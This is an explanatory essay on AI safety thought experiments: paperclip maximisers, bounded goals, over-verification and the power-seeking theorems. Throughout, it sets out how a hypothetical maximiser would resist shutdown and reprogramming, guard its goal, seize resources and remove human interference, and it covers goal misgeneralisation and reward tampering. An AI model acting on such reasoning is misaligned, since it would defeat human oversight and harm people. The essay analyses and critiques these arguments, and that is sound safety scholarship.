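# Harmless-looking goals with extreme outcomes, and whether a system stops when its goal is met

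## Goals, optimisers and what it means to finish

Writers on AI safety often reason from small imaginary tasks. Someone asks a very capable machine for paperclips or a carton of milk, and the writer works out what the machine would do. Many of these stories end badly because the best plan for a trivial task uses everything within the machine's reach. An obvious fix is to limit the goal, for example to one million paperclips and no more. People disagree about whether this works. Some expect the machine to keep checking, guarding or redoing the finished job, while others expect a well-bounded task to end, as most tasks do. Both sides use terms from decision theory and computer science, and much of their disagreement is about what exactly the goal was.

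### Choosing the best plan

An optimiser is a system that searches among possible actions for those that score best by some measure. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter definition, in which the search must run inside the system and the system must explicitly represent the measure. The paper's counterexample is a bottle cap, which holds water in a bottle very reliably but does no searching itself, because its designer did that. Good results are therefore not enough to identify an optimiser without knowing how the system works inside.

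A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues only because it helps with a final goal. For a robot whose final goal is clean dishes, getting hot water and staying switched on are instrumental goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, where "intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. A highly intelligent machine could have counting the grains of sand on a particular beach as its only final goal. He also argued that systems with very different final goals would have reason to use many of the same means. Instrumental pressure here means the reason a final goal gives a system to seek resources, survival or freedom from interference.

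None of this requires urges. Bostrom points out that people have no "drive" to file tax returns, but they file them because not filing would interfere with nearly all their other goals. His argument about survival applies only if the final goal concerns the future and the system's continued existence makes success more likely. This condition is important for finished tasks, because a goal that no future event can help or hurt gives the system no reason to continue existing.

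To compare plans whose results are uncertain, a system needs a number for each outcome. A utility function assigns these numbers, giving higher ones to outcomes the system prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes the expected utility of an action A as the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o) × U(o), where P(o) is the probability of o if the system takes A and U(o) is the utility of o. A maximiser is a system that always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

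Suppose a kitchen robot faces ten dirty plates, and its utility function simply counts clean plates at bedtime. It has two plans.

- Washing by hand will certainly get eight plates clean. Expected utility: 8.
- The dishwasher has a 90% chance of cleaning all ten and a 10% chance of breaking down and cleaning none. Expected utility: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

With the original utility function, the maximiser starts the dishwasher. If the function instead gives 1 when at least eight plates are clean and 0 otherwise, washing by hand has an expected utility of 1 and using the dishwasher has 0.9, so the maximiser washes by hand. Its choice changes only because the utility function does, since the plates, the plans and the odds are the same in both cases.

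A maximiser chooses the action with the highest expected utility, however small the margin, so it picks 9 over 8.999 just as it picks 9 over 8. It gives no weight to anything the utility function leaves out, such as the electricity bill or the noise. When several actions tie for the top, the theory permits any of them, and when all available actions tie, the system is indifferent. A satisficer instead accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set threshold, so with the plate-counting function and a threshold of 7 it would accept either plan.

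### One chore, three goals

The instruction "do the dishes" could describe at least three goals that lead to different behaviour once the sink is empty.

Getting as many dishes clean as possible is a count goal, a goal for which more instances are always better. A system with this goal has no reason to stop when the sink is empty, because there are more dishes next door and factories can make more. The standard example in the literature is the paperclip maximiser, which Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* defines as a system that always prefers whichever action it expects to lead to more paperclips.

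Or the goal might be that the dishes now in the sink become clean. This is an event goal, which is permanently satisfied once the event happens. If the last of those dishes becomes clean at 8:40, the goal is still met even if a plate is dirty at 9:00. The matching utility function assigns 1 to every history in which those dishes become clean and 0 to the rest.

Finally, the goal might be to keep the kitchen free of dirty dishes. This is a state goal, which requires a condition to hold and keep holding. The dirty plate at nine now counts as a failure, and a child approaching with a sandwich is a threat to the goal because the child may dirty another plate.

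English sometimes shows whether an activity has an end point. People wash *the dishes* in an hour but wash *dishes* for an hour, and only the phrase with "in" implies an end. English has no equally convenient way to distinguish an event, getting the dishes clean, from a state, the dishes being clean. "Make sure the dishes are clean" can mean either, and the speaker usually hasn't considered which one she means. She doesn't need to, because the person washing them knows her, gets tired and has other things to do. An optimiser given only the goal has none of this to help it work out what she meant or when to stop.

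Software engineers make a similar distinction in requirements engineering, the craft of stating what a system must do. Van Lamsweerde's survey *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* describes "achieve" goals, which require a property to hold at some future point; "maintain" goals, which require it to hold at every future point unless some other property holds; and "optimize" goals, which favour behaviour that better secures a target. These closely match event, state and count goals, though an "optimize" goal need not involve counting anything.

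van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, put a similar distinction into temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. If φ stands for "the dishes are clean", then ◇φ means that φ holds eventually and □φ means that it always holds. A single symbol separates a robot that finishes from a robot that never can. The notation also covers mixed cases. One can ask for clean dishes until the guests leave, which is a state goal with an end. One can ask for clean dishes every day, and then the same event falls due again each morning.

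### Clean, believed clean, switched off

"Has it finished?" can mean three different things: whether the world satisfies the goal, whether the estimate that guides the system's choices indicates that it does, and whether the program has stopped running. Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose a robot is washing dishes. It might record a clean plate as greasy because its camera is fogged, or record a plate as clean when there is still grease underneath. A timer might also cut the power while the sink is still half full.

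In the designs that van Riemsdijk and colleagues describe, when an agent stops depends on what it believes. The agent stores its beliefs and goals separately, and each goal has conditions for activating, suspending or dropping it. The agent drops an achievement goal, their term for an event goal, once it believes that the goal has been achieved or has become impossible. If a plan finishes and the agent believes neither, it makes a new plan and tries again. The robot with the fogged camera would therefore wash clean plates all night, because the test depends on its beliefs and not on the actual state of the dishes.

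With a state goal, an agent with the same architecture suspends the goal while it believes the condition holds and reactivates the goal when it believes the condition has failed. It drops the goal only if the programmer adds a condition for doing so. Even then, the program keeps running and may adopt other goals. The idea that commitments need explicit conditions for release is older than these designs. In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque built it into a general theory of intention, in which an agent keeps a commitment until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible.

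In all of these systems, a person has written the rule for when to stop. A pure maximiser has no such rule and takes whichever action has the highest expected utility. *Task goal*, an article on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety research, illustrates the problem using the enchanted broomstick from Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice", which has to fill a cauldron by one o'clock. No outcome is better than a full cauldron, but the broomstick's cameras or memory might be faulty, so the probability it gives to the cauldron being full never quite reaches 1. If another bucket raises that probability from 0.9990 to 0.9991, adding it is better than stopping, so the broomstick keeps pouring long after the cauldron is full and floods the workshop.

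The argument that an agent will keep working on a finished task assumes that some further action can always make success slightly more probable, that the utility function doesn't penalise effort, and that the agent's beliefs come in degrees. An agent that recorded a probability of 0.999 as a plain "yes" and dropped the goal would stop. Much of the disagreement about finished tasks is over which of these two kinds of agent is meant.

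There are six things a system might do after completion, and different goals favour different ones:

- Shut down. The program ends, or the machine turns itself off.
- Idle. The program keeps running and does nothing in particular.
- Check. It inspects the plates again, or recounts them. Over-verification is the extreme case, in which a system spends ever more resources on making sure that a finished task is really finished.
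- Guard. It protects the result, perhaps by locking the kitchen. A state goal gives an obvious reason to do this.
- Repeat. It does the job again, because its goal counts instances, because the job falls due again, or because it has lost the record of having done it.
- Undo. It reverses its own work. A robot that scores a point for every act of washing has reason to dirty the plates and start over; a robot with a penalty for lasting changes to the kitchen might put the grease back.

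A system with nothing left to gain will not necessarily stop. If an event goal has certainly come about, and the utility function covers nothing else, then every remaining action has the same expected utility, whether it is shutting down, idling or smashing plates. What the system does next depends on how it was designed to break ties. The tie-breaking rule may be a detail that nobody thought about, such as the order in which the program lists its options.

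### The goal a person states and the goal a system has

The examples so far have assumed a goal for the robot, but modern AI systems acquire their goals less directly. Developers choose an objective, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system until its behaviour scores well on that objective. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish what a system has been optimised for from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. They imagine an agent that is rewarded in training for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. Because "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in these mazes, the agent may head for either the doors or the furniture in a maze with blue doors and red furniture.

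The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This is usually called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which presented the first experimental demonstrations, defines it as an agent keeping its skills in a new setting but using them to pursue the wrong goal. It differs from goal misspecification, which is a mistake in the instructions. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the wrong goal can emerge even when the specification is correct.

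*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for two goals that produce the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour elsewhere. Goals that differ in what counts as finishing seem naturally prone to this. Suppose that every training session for the kitchen robot ends when the last plate is clean. A robot with the event goal and a robot with the state goal would then behave identically and earn the same reward, because no session lasts until the dirty plate at nine o'clock. The developers could have clearly written "wash these dishes once" and still not know which robot they had.

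A system's behaviour is a limited guide to its goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such agents. They tested a language model run in a loop, where it chose an action, saw the result and chose again. The agent had to reach a goal square on a small grid. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and got through in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, leaving the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. It may have acquired a slight goal of holding keys, or keys may just be distracting, and the counts don't show which. The study also tested only one fairly small model on a toy problem.

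The gap can also work in people's favour. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) told GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. An answer in conversation is weak evidence about what an agent would do with a laboratory, but it suggests that a narrow instruction need not give a system a narrow goal.

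Thorstad argues more broadly that an agent won't necessarily do something just because it is useful for its goal. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank, since he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that it may not be obvious that AI agents are well modelled as optimising goals.

The thought experiments set these doubts aside by assuming a system that has only the narrow goal and no scruples. Thorstad's point about the bank doesn't affect the reasoning about what such a system would do, because the system has nothing like his regard for other people. His point does count against the inference from this imaginary system to a real one, which needs evidence about what training produces.

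## Paperclips without limit, and the proof of a theorem

The paperclip maximiser began as a passing example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). The paper lists ways in which a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, would differ from earlier technologies. One is that its motives need not resemble human ones. Its sole goal could be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. In a later example of what could go wrong, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

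Eliezer Yudkowsky had mentioned paperclips a few months earlier, in March 2003, on the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts discussed future technology. He remembers writing an earlier and fuller version, though nobody seems to have found it. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry by Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon, reports his later explanation that people gave the system some other goal, and its internal processes converged on one that looks completely arbitrary to a human. The entry's new title refers to tiny molecular squiggles that happen to be shaped like paperclips. The 2003 message mentions paperclips only in passing, so one can't tell from it whether he had this in mind at the time or a badly worded order.

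The two versions suggest different remedies. In Bostrom's, somebody asked for as many paperclips as possible and could have asked for a million instead, though that raises problems of its own. In Yudkowsky's, the goal emerged inside the system, so there is no instruction to correct, and nobody chose whether the goal would have an end. The maze agent may have learned to head for red things in a similar way, when its designers wanted it to head for doors. Once the system has the goal, the reasoning about what it would do is the same either way.

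### What follows from counting paperclips

Yudkowsky defines the utility function as linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. A clip that lasts an hour scores 3,600, and so do two clips that last half an hour each. "Linear" means the billionth clip adds as much as an equally long-lasting first clip.

Suppose a machine with this utility function must choose between two plans. The first will certainly produce a million clips of one gram each. The second has a 1% chance of turning the whole Earth into one-gram clips and a 99% chance of producing nothing. The Earth's mass is about 6 × 10²⁷ grams, so if all the clips last equally long, the machine can simply compare numbers of clips:

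- Certain plan: 10⁶ clips.
- Gamble: 0.01 × 6 × 10²⁷ = 6 × 10²⁵ expected clips.

The gamble has 6 × 10¹⁹ times the expected utility of the certain clips. The machine would still take it if the chance of success were one in a billion billion, since the break-even probability is about 1.7 × 10⁻²². Even if the certain clips lasted ten billion years and the Earth's worth of clips lasted one second, the gamble would have about 190 times the expected utility.

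Most people would refuse such a gamble because they care about the Earth for other reasons, which the machine's utility function doesn't include. In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a conversation published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, he argues that answering two factual questions is enough to make a paperclip maximiser: how many paperclips a policy would produce, and which policy would produce a very large number. He asks the listener to imagine a visitor from another dimension who offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. People would make a great many paperclips, but they would also keep growing food, doing research and defending themselves, because they couldn't make paperclips otherwise. A machine that values paperclips for their own sake would have the same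 reasons to make them and to maintain whatever it needs to keep making them, even without the visitor's offer.

The most direct of these reasons is to acquire resources, since more matter means more clips. But the machine has no reason to make the clips straight away. It could turn a tonne of steel into a million clips today. If it instead builds a tonne of equipment that doubles itself every year, it will have 1,024 tonnes after ten years, enough for about a billion clips. Waiting means going without a million clips for ten years, which is trivial compared with the lifetime of the universe. A paperclip maximiser might therefore spend its first decades building mines, power stations and more machines, and make hardly any paperclips.

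Human bodies are a tiny part of this supply. Together they weigh roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ grams, about one part in fifteen trillion of the planet's mass. But the utility function includes nothing that would outweigh even that small gain, and people also live on top of the rest of the material. Yudkowsky made this point in his much-repeated remark that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but can use your atoms for something else.

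The machine also has a reason to stay switched on, whether or not it has anything like a fear of death. If it makes a million clips a day, each day it is off means a million fewer clips. Bostrom points out in his 2012 paper that software agents can switch bodies or make exact duplicates of themselves, so a paperclip program could let one data centre be destroyed as long as another was running the same program.

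Stephen Omohundro made the point about survival with a chess-playing robot in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). The rules of chess don't mention off switches, but the robot can't win games while it is turned off. He argued that, unless its designers took special care, such a robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He called such tendencies "basic drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

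If someone proposed reprogramming the paperclip machine to make staples, the machine would assess the proposal with its current utility function. A future of staples is worth almost nothing by that function, so the machine has reason to prevent the change. Bostrom thinks that keeping the goal is in a sense even more basic than survival, because a copy with the same goal is an adequate replacement for the agent, but a survivor with a different goal is not. He also lists exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt a goal of keeping its promises if others could inspect its goals and would trade only with an agent they could trust.

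Southan, Ward and Semler object to this part of the argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). They argue that an agent that gives up a goal does not fail to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has the one it gave up. Skill at choosing means would therefore not, on its own, require an agent to preserve its goals.

The objection works against the claim that every rational agent must protect its goals, but it is less effective against a maximiser. Editing the goal is an action, and the machine must decide whether to take it while it still has the old goal. Bostrom's 2003 paper had assumed that an agent evaluates its options by the goals it holds at the time. If the machine is choosing between accepting the staple program and locking the door, locking the door leads to more paperclips, and a maximiser takes that action by definition. The argument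 would not apply to a system whose goals could shift without any such decision, and modern AI systems may turn out to be like that.

Better thinking also helps a machine make paperclips, because a more capable machine finds better ways to mine, build and plan. In the standard model, the value of a piece of information is the expected utility of deciding with it minus the expected utility of deciding without it, so information that could never change a decision has no value. The paperclip maker therefore has no reason to study medieval poetry unless doing so could affect one of its decisions. The argument also doesn't require a machine that becomes vastly more capable by rewriting itself. In the 2018 conversation, Yudkowsky said that he would have put much more weight on self-improvement ten years earlier. AlphaZero had learned to play board games at a superhuman level without understanding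 or redesigning itself in any deep way.

Finally, anyone who might switch the machine off, reprogram it or compete for the steel reduces the expected number of clips. The machine therefore has reason to remove such interference, but it need not use violence. While people are stronger than the machine, or useful to it as suppliers and customers, cooperation may well produce more paperclips. Bostrom warns that this good behaviour lasts only as long as circumstances make it the better way to produce them.

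Very little in these derivations depends on paperclips. Very different final goals favour many of the same means, a claim Bostrom calls the instrumental convergence thesis. The claim covers a wide range of goals and situations, but not all of them. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to gather resources easily or has rivals of similar strength. The extreme behaviour in the paperclip story comes from combining a goal that more resources always advance with an agent that can get them with almost no loss to that goal.

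### A limit on utility is not a limit on paperclips

A natural repair is to cap the utility. Suppose the utility of n clips is n / (n + 1,000,000). A million clips then score 0.5, a billion score about 0.999, and no number of clips scores 1.

The machine now takes the certain million, because that is worth 0.5 and the 1% chance of the Earth is worth about 0.01. A ceiling stops a maximiser from accepting very poor odds for an enormous prize.

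Putting a bound on the utility doesn't make the machine stop. Once it has its million clips, another clip raises the utility by about a quarter of a millionth, which is enough reason for a maximiser to make it. At a trillion clips, the next one still adds about 10⁻¹⁸. Gans (2017) gives the general condition in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, an economic model of the paperclip story. If the machine is stronger than everyone else, and one more unit of resources would still raise its utility when it already holds everything, then the only equilibrium is one in which it takes everything. A bounded utility function can meet this condition because it can keep rising forever without reaching its bound.

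A ceiling and a penalty for using resources can together stop the machine, though neither does alone. Suppose each clip carries a penalty of 10⁻¹² for the electricity and steel. With the ceiling in place, the machine stops at about 999 million clips, where the benefit of another clip has fallen to the size of the penalty. With the original linear function, each clip adds a full unit for every second it lasts, so the same penalty makes no practical difference. The designer still has to get both the ceiling and the penalty roughly right.

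Making a machine discount the future, so that it counts later gains for less, doesn't necessarily stop it from seeking distant resources either. Bostrom replies that the discount also applies to what the machine spends to get them. The resources brought in by a probe launched a hundred million years from now are worth almost nothing today, but so are the resources used to launch it.

### Proving the Riemann hypothesis

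In the other famous example, a machine has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a single proof would complete its goal. The hypothesis is an unproved conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a mathematical function, with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) attributes the example to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who imagined that such a machine might rationally turn the planet, and everyone on it, into computing equipment.

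Proving a theorem is an event goal, so a second proof adds nothing. But the machine still has reasons to acquire resources before it finds the first one. Suppose it gives itself a 30% chance of ever finding a proof on the laboratory's computers and a 60% chance with a planet's worth of computers, but a 10% chance of being stopped for good while seizing the planet. Trying to seize the planet gives it a 54% chance of finding a proof (0.9 × 0.6), which is better than 30%, so a maximiser that cares only about the proof tries it. It may find the proof a week later and have no further use for the computers, but it would also have no reason to restore the planet.

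An easy theorem gives the machine less reason to seize more computers. If the laboratory's computers will succeed with probability 0.999, a plan that carries a 10% risk of being stopped is worse, so the machine uses the computers it already has. The paperclip maker, by contrast, always has another clip to make. With an event goal, the pressure to acquire resources depends on how much doubt remains about success and how risky it is to reduce that doubt by force. People who expect bounded tasks to be safe are usually thinking of easy tasks, but Minsky chose one of the hardest problems in mathematics.

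The proof may also never come. If the hypothesis is false, there is no valid proof to find. A machine that found a counterexample would be indifferent between all its actions if its goal was strictly to prove the hypothesis, not to settle it either way. If the hypothesis is true but unprovable from the machine's axioms, the machine might never learn this, and it would have reason to keep searching with every resource it could get. A machine with an event goal and no deadline can therefore use as much matter as one with a count goal, if the event doesn't happen.

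Alongside the Riemann example, Multicore and colleagues describe a machine whose goal is to eliminate cancer, which could succeed by instantly vaporising all humans. Minsky's machine does harm while working towards a proof that its makers wanted, whereas killing everyone would itself achieve the cancer machine's goal, because the goal as worded covers a result that nobody wanted. More computing power in the laboratory would make Minsky's machine safer, but it wouldn't fix the wording of the cancer goal.

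### When there is nothing left to make paperclips from

The paperclip maker's expansion eventually ends. Bostrom describes a sphere of machinery growing outwards from the home planet at some fraction of the speed of light, until the accelerating expansion of the universe puts the remaining matter permanently out of reach. By then the machine has converted everything it can into paperclips, except the factories, the probes and the computers it runs on.

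Whether the paperclip machine also converts its own machinery depends on its utility function. If the function counts every clip ever made, and no more raw material is coming, the machinery would add more to the total as clips. The machine would dismantle its factories and then as much of itself as it could, leaving only some last piece needed to bend the wire. It would not preserve itself, because survival was only a means of making clips. Bostrom mentions similar behavior in the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs.

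Yudkowsky's function also counts the seconds that each clip lasts, which gives the machine a reason to remain as a caretaker. Clips corrode, collide and fall into stars. If the stock is the mass of the Earth in clips, 6 × 10²⁷ of them, and the caretaker weighs a million tonnes, dismantling the caretaker would yield 10¹² more clips, an increase of about one part in six quadrillion. The caretaker is more useful intact if it lengthens the average life of a clip by more than that fraction. The machine would presumably keep a small maintenance fleet, supply it sparingly, and dismantle each part once it could no longer protect more than its own weight in clips.

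A paperclip maximiser might well stop operating because its parts had become more useful as raw material, or because it had run out of energy, but not because there were enough paperclips.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Each of these arguments is about one goal, so a sceptic may suspect that the writers chose convenient ones. Turner and colleagues tried to settle the matter mathematically by asking what is best for most goals.

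The theorem is set in a Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making. The model has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. It is optimal if no other policy beats it for the given reward function and discount rate.

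They define the power of a state as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from there. Writing R for a reward function drawn at random, R(s) for the reward in state s, and V(s, γ) for the best discounted total of rewards that any policy can obtain starting from s, the definition is:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average over R of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A state the agent can never leave then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can move in one step to either of two states and stay there, the POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With three states to choose from, it is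 3/4.

A small example shows why keeping options open is best for most goals. An agent can go left, which switches it off for good, or right, to a junction where it can choose between two rooms, A and B, and stay there forever. It maximises its long-run average reward, so only its final state matters. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of them, and going right is best in the other four.

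The theorem extends this counting argument. If the options on one side of a choice contain a copy of the options on the other, swapping the labels of the states turns a reward function that favours the smaller side into one that favours the larger, so at least as many goals favour the larger side. Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with the right symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. For an agent that maximises its average reward, most reward functions also make it optimal to head towards larger sets of possible final states. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down or destroy it have these symmetries, because being off is a single final state, while staying on leads to many.

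The theorem concerns optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave trained, real-world policies for future work. They make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible. The result about final states assumes that the agent gives full weight to the long run. If the agent cares only about the next step, and rewards are distributed identically and independently across states, then going left and going right in their example are equally likely to be best. The theorem also covers most reward functions rather than all of them. For example, a reward function that gives 1 for being switched off and 0 for everything else makes switching off optimal. Because paperclips are one particular goal, the theorem doesn't establish what a paperclip maximiser would do. That conclusion has to come from the arithmetic about clips. The theorem is more useful when nobody knows what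 the goal is, as in Yudkowsky's version of the story.

More power isn't always the better choice either. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. The first move is optimal with probability 1/3, and the second with probability 2/3. The thesis calls seeking power in such a case a detour. A traveller going to the next village has no reason to drive to the airport first, even though she could reach far more places from there.

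David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems do not establish that artificial agents are likely to seek power and disempower humanity. POWER, as defined, includes behavior that falls far short of that. A cleaning robot that avoids falling down the stairs is seeking POWER, since a broken robot has fewer options, and nobody is worse off for it. The paperclip story also requires that the most useful options be ones people currently hold, and that the agent be able to take them.

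In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but he doubts that it predicts much, because without knowing an agent's goals one often can't say which of its options gives it more power. Whether a bank or a newspaper gives its owner more power, for example, depends on what the owner wants. He thinks the claim is more informative about an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. The paperclip story assumes such an agent, so Tarsney's doubts do little to weaken it, though they count against applying it to an ordinary system with modest abilities and many rivals.

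### A paperclip maker that declines to build something stronger

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, accepts the paperclip maker's goal but questions whether it would acquire the power it needs. His model is a "jungle" economy, in which stronger agents take what weaker ones have. The machine starts with no strength but can spend resources to gain it, and each increase lets it take from people slightly stronger than its previous victims. If every step brings in more resources than it uses, the machine becomes the strongest agent and takes everything. To begin, it must also be able to overpower the weakest person without spending any resources.

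Gans adds two assumptions to this usual story. The machine can improve itself only by switching on other AI systems with specialised goals, and becoming more powerful requires a specialist in accumulating power. The paperclip maker then faces the same problem that people face with it. The specialist would be stronger than the paperclip maker and have a different goal, so it would take the paperclip maker's resources, along with everyone else's, to get more power. Switching it on would lead to zero paperclips and leaving it off would lead to some, so the paperclip maker leaves it off. It does switch on research specialists, which can't seize anything, and it gets its steel by trading. In this model, the paperclip maker's existence can't make people worse off.

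Gans doubts it would help if the maker gave the specialist a better goal, such as gathering power, handing over the proceeds and then stopping. Like the broomstick filling its cauldron, the specialist could never be certain that its job was done, and since switching itself off would be irreversible, it would keep accumulating power. In his model, the paperclip maker is safe for humanity partly because it can't rely on its own specialist to stop.

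Gans acknowledges that his conclusion depends on the assumption about specialists. If a system can improve itself and reliably keep its original goal, it doesn't need a dangerous subordinate, and the usual paperclip argument applies again. Copying the machine exactly might also avoid the problem, depending on how the goal is worded. A machine whose goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist would not conflict with a copy that has the same goal. Multicore and colleagues describe a machine that maximises the paperclips in its own collection, and two of those would compete with each other.

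Gans's paperclip maker is certain that the specialist would leave it with nothing. Suppose instead that the specialist has a small chance of handing over the Earth, and that the maker can produce a million clips without its help. By the earlier arithmetic, a maker with Yudkowsky's linear function should switch the specialist on if that chance is above about 1.7 × 10⁻²², and it is hard to see how any machine could be sure enough of betrayal to put the chance lower. With the bounded function, the chance must be above one half. Gans's argument for restraint is therefore much stronger for a paperclip maker whose utility levels off than for the one in the standard definition.

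Venkat Arun, a computer scientist, suggests that if a paperclip maker went ahead, some of its machines could escape its control and evolve into a small ecosystem, just elusive enough to survive its defences, much as some viruses may have begun as pieces of a cell's genetic material that escaped and gained the ability to replicate. This is speculation, but it applies Gans's problem to ordinary factory equipment. A machine that fills space with self-copying probes has to keep every one of them making paperclips, over distances at which a correction may take thousands of years to arrive.

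## Exactly one million paperclips, and why a system might keep counting

A machine told to make as many paperclips as possible has no point at which to stop, so an obvious fix is to ask for a fixed number. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine asked for a million clips still might not stop. Instead of building one factory, making the clips and halting, as one would hope, it might count them, inspect each one, count them again, and then build more and more computers to search for some obscure way it could have failed.

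In what Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion, an agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment that serves its goal, and as a side effect destroys whatever people could have made of the future. The product can be small and harmless. A million paperclips at a gram each weigh one tonne, and the damage comes from the counting machines and computers the agent builds around them. Bostrom assumes a machine so far ahead of everyone else that nobody can stop it.

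He begins with a system that seems even less likely to expand, one that has seized control of its own reward signal and fixed it at the maximum. The system still has a use for the outside world, because the signal has to continue and one more backup would always make an interruption slightly less likely. If it can't think of another backup, it can build more computers to look for one. Keeping the reward going is a state goal, so it's easy to see why the work never ends. The paperclips are a harder case, because making a million of them looks like a job with an end.

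### "At least" and "exactly"

Suppose the goal is at least one million good paperclips, and one clip in a thousand comes out faulty. A machine that makes 1,001,000 clips has only about an even chance of having a million good ones. With 1,001,100 clips the chance is about 99.9%, and with another hundred the chance of falling short is less than one in a billion. The machine can improve its chances this way without identifying the faulty clips. Extra clips never make it less likely to meet the goal, so it can keep making them.

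The machine can check whether it has made a million good paperclips only through its sensors and records, which could be wrong. Bostrom argues that a sensible agent would therefore always assign some probability, perhaps an astronomically small one, to having failed. He adds that there is "nothing to be lost by continuing paperclip production", so the machine keeps making paperclips.

If the goal is exactly one million paperclips, making one extra is a failure. Bostrom's machine must check whether a clip is missing before it makes another, so it turns from making clips to counting them.

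### The arithmetic of recounting

Suppose a machine's utility is 1 if there are exactly a million good paperclips and 0 otherwise. When the machine finishes its production run, the chance of an error is 1%. Each recount finds and fixes 90% of the remaining errors.

| Recounts | Chance of error left | Utility gained by the latest recount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
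| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 |
| 4 | 0.000001 | 0.000009 |
| 5 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000009 |

If recounting doesn't reduce utility, the machine never stops, because it is a maximiser and each recount's gain, though a tenth of the previous one, is still above zero. If each recount reduces utility by 0.000001, the fourth is still worth making but the fifth isn't, so the machine stops after four.

The size of the penalty for each recount has little effect on when the machine stops. If the penalty were a million times smaller, the machine would stop after ten recounts instead of four. A designer could set it wrong by several orders of magnitude and the machine would still finish the same afternoon. But there must be some penalty, and it must also apply to anything else the machine could do to reduce the error, such as building a better counter or getting another machine to do the counting.

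Bostrom's 2012 paper makes the same condition explicit. A footnote describes a machine asked to make 32 paperclips. It would test them again and again, acquiring more resources for the tests, "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so" and if no other action had a higher expected utility. The book's version is better known, but readers can easily miss how much the machine's behavior depends on those two conditions.

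### Checking and mending

The footnote also mentions that the machine corrects any errors it finds when it recounts the paperclips. Counting alone would not raise the probability of success on average.

Suppose the machine gives success a probability of 0.99 at the end of its production run, and a recount would detect 90% of errors with no false positives. With probability 0.009 the recount finds an error, and the probability of success drops to 0. With probability 0.991 it finds none, and the probability of success rises to about 0.999. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.99. The same is true of any check, because an agent that expected a check to leave it more confident on average ought to be that confident already.

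In 0.9% of cases, the recount finds an error and the machine corrects it by making the missing clip or removing the extra one. These corrections raise the overall probability of success from 0.99 to 0.999.

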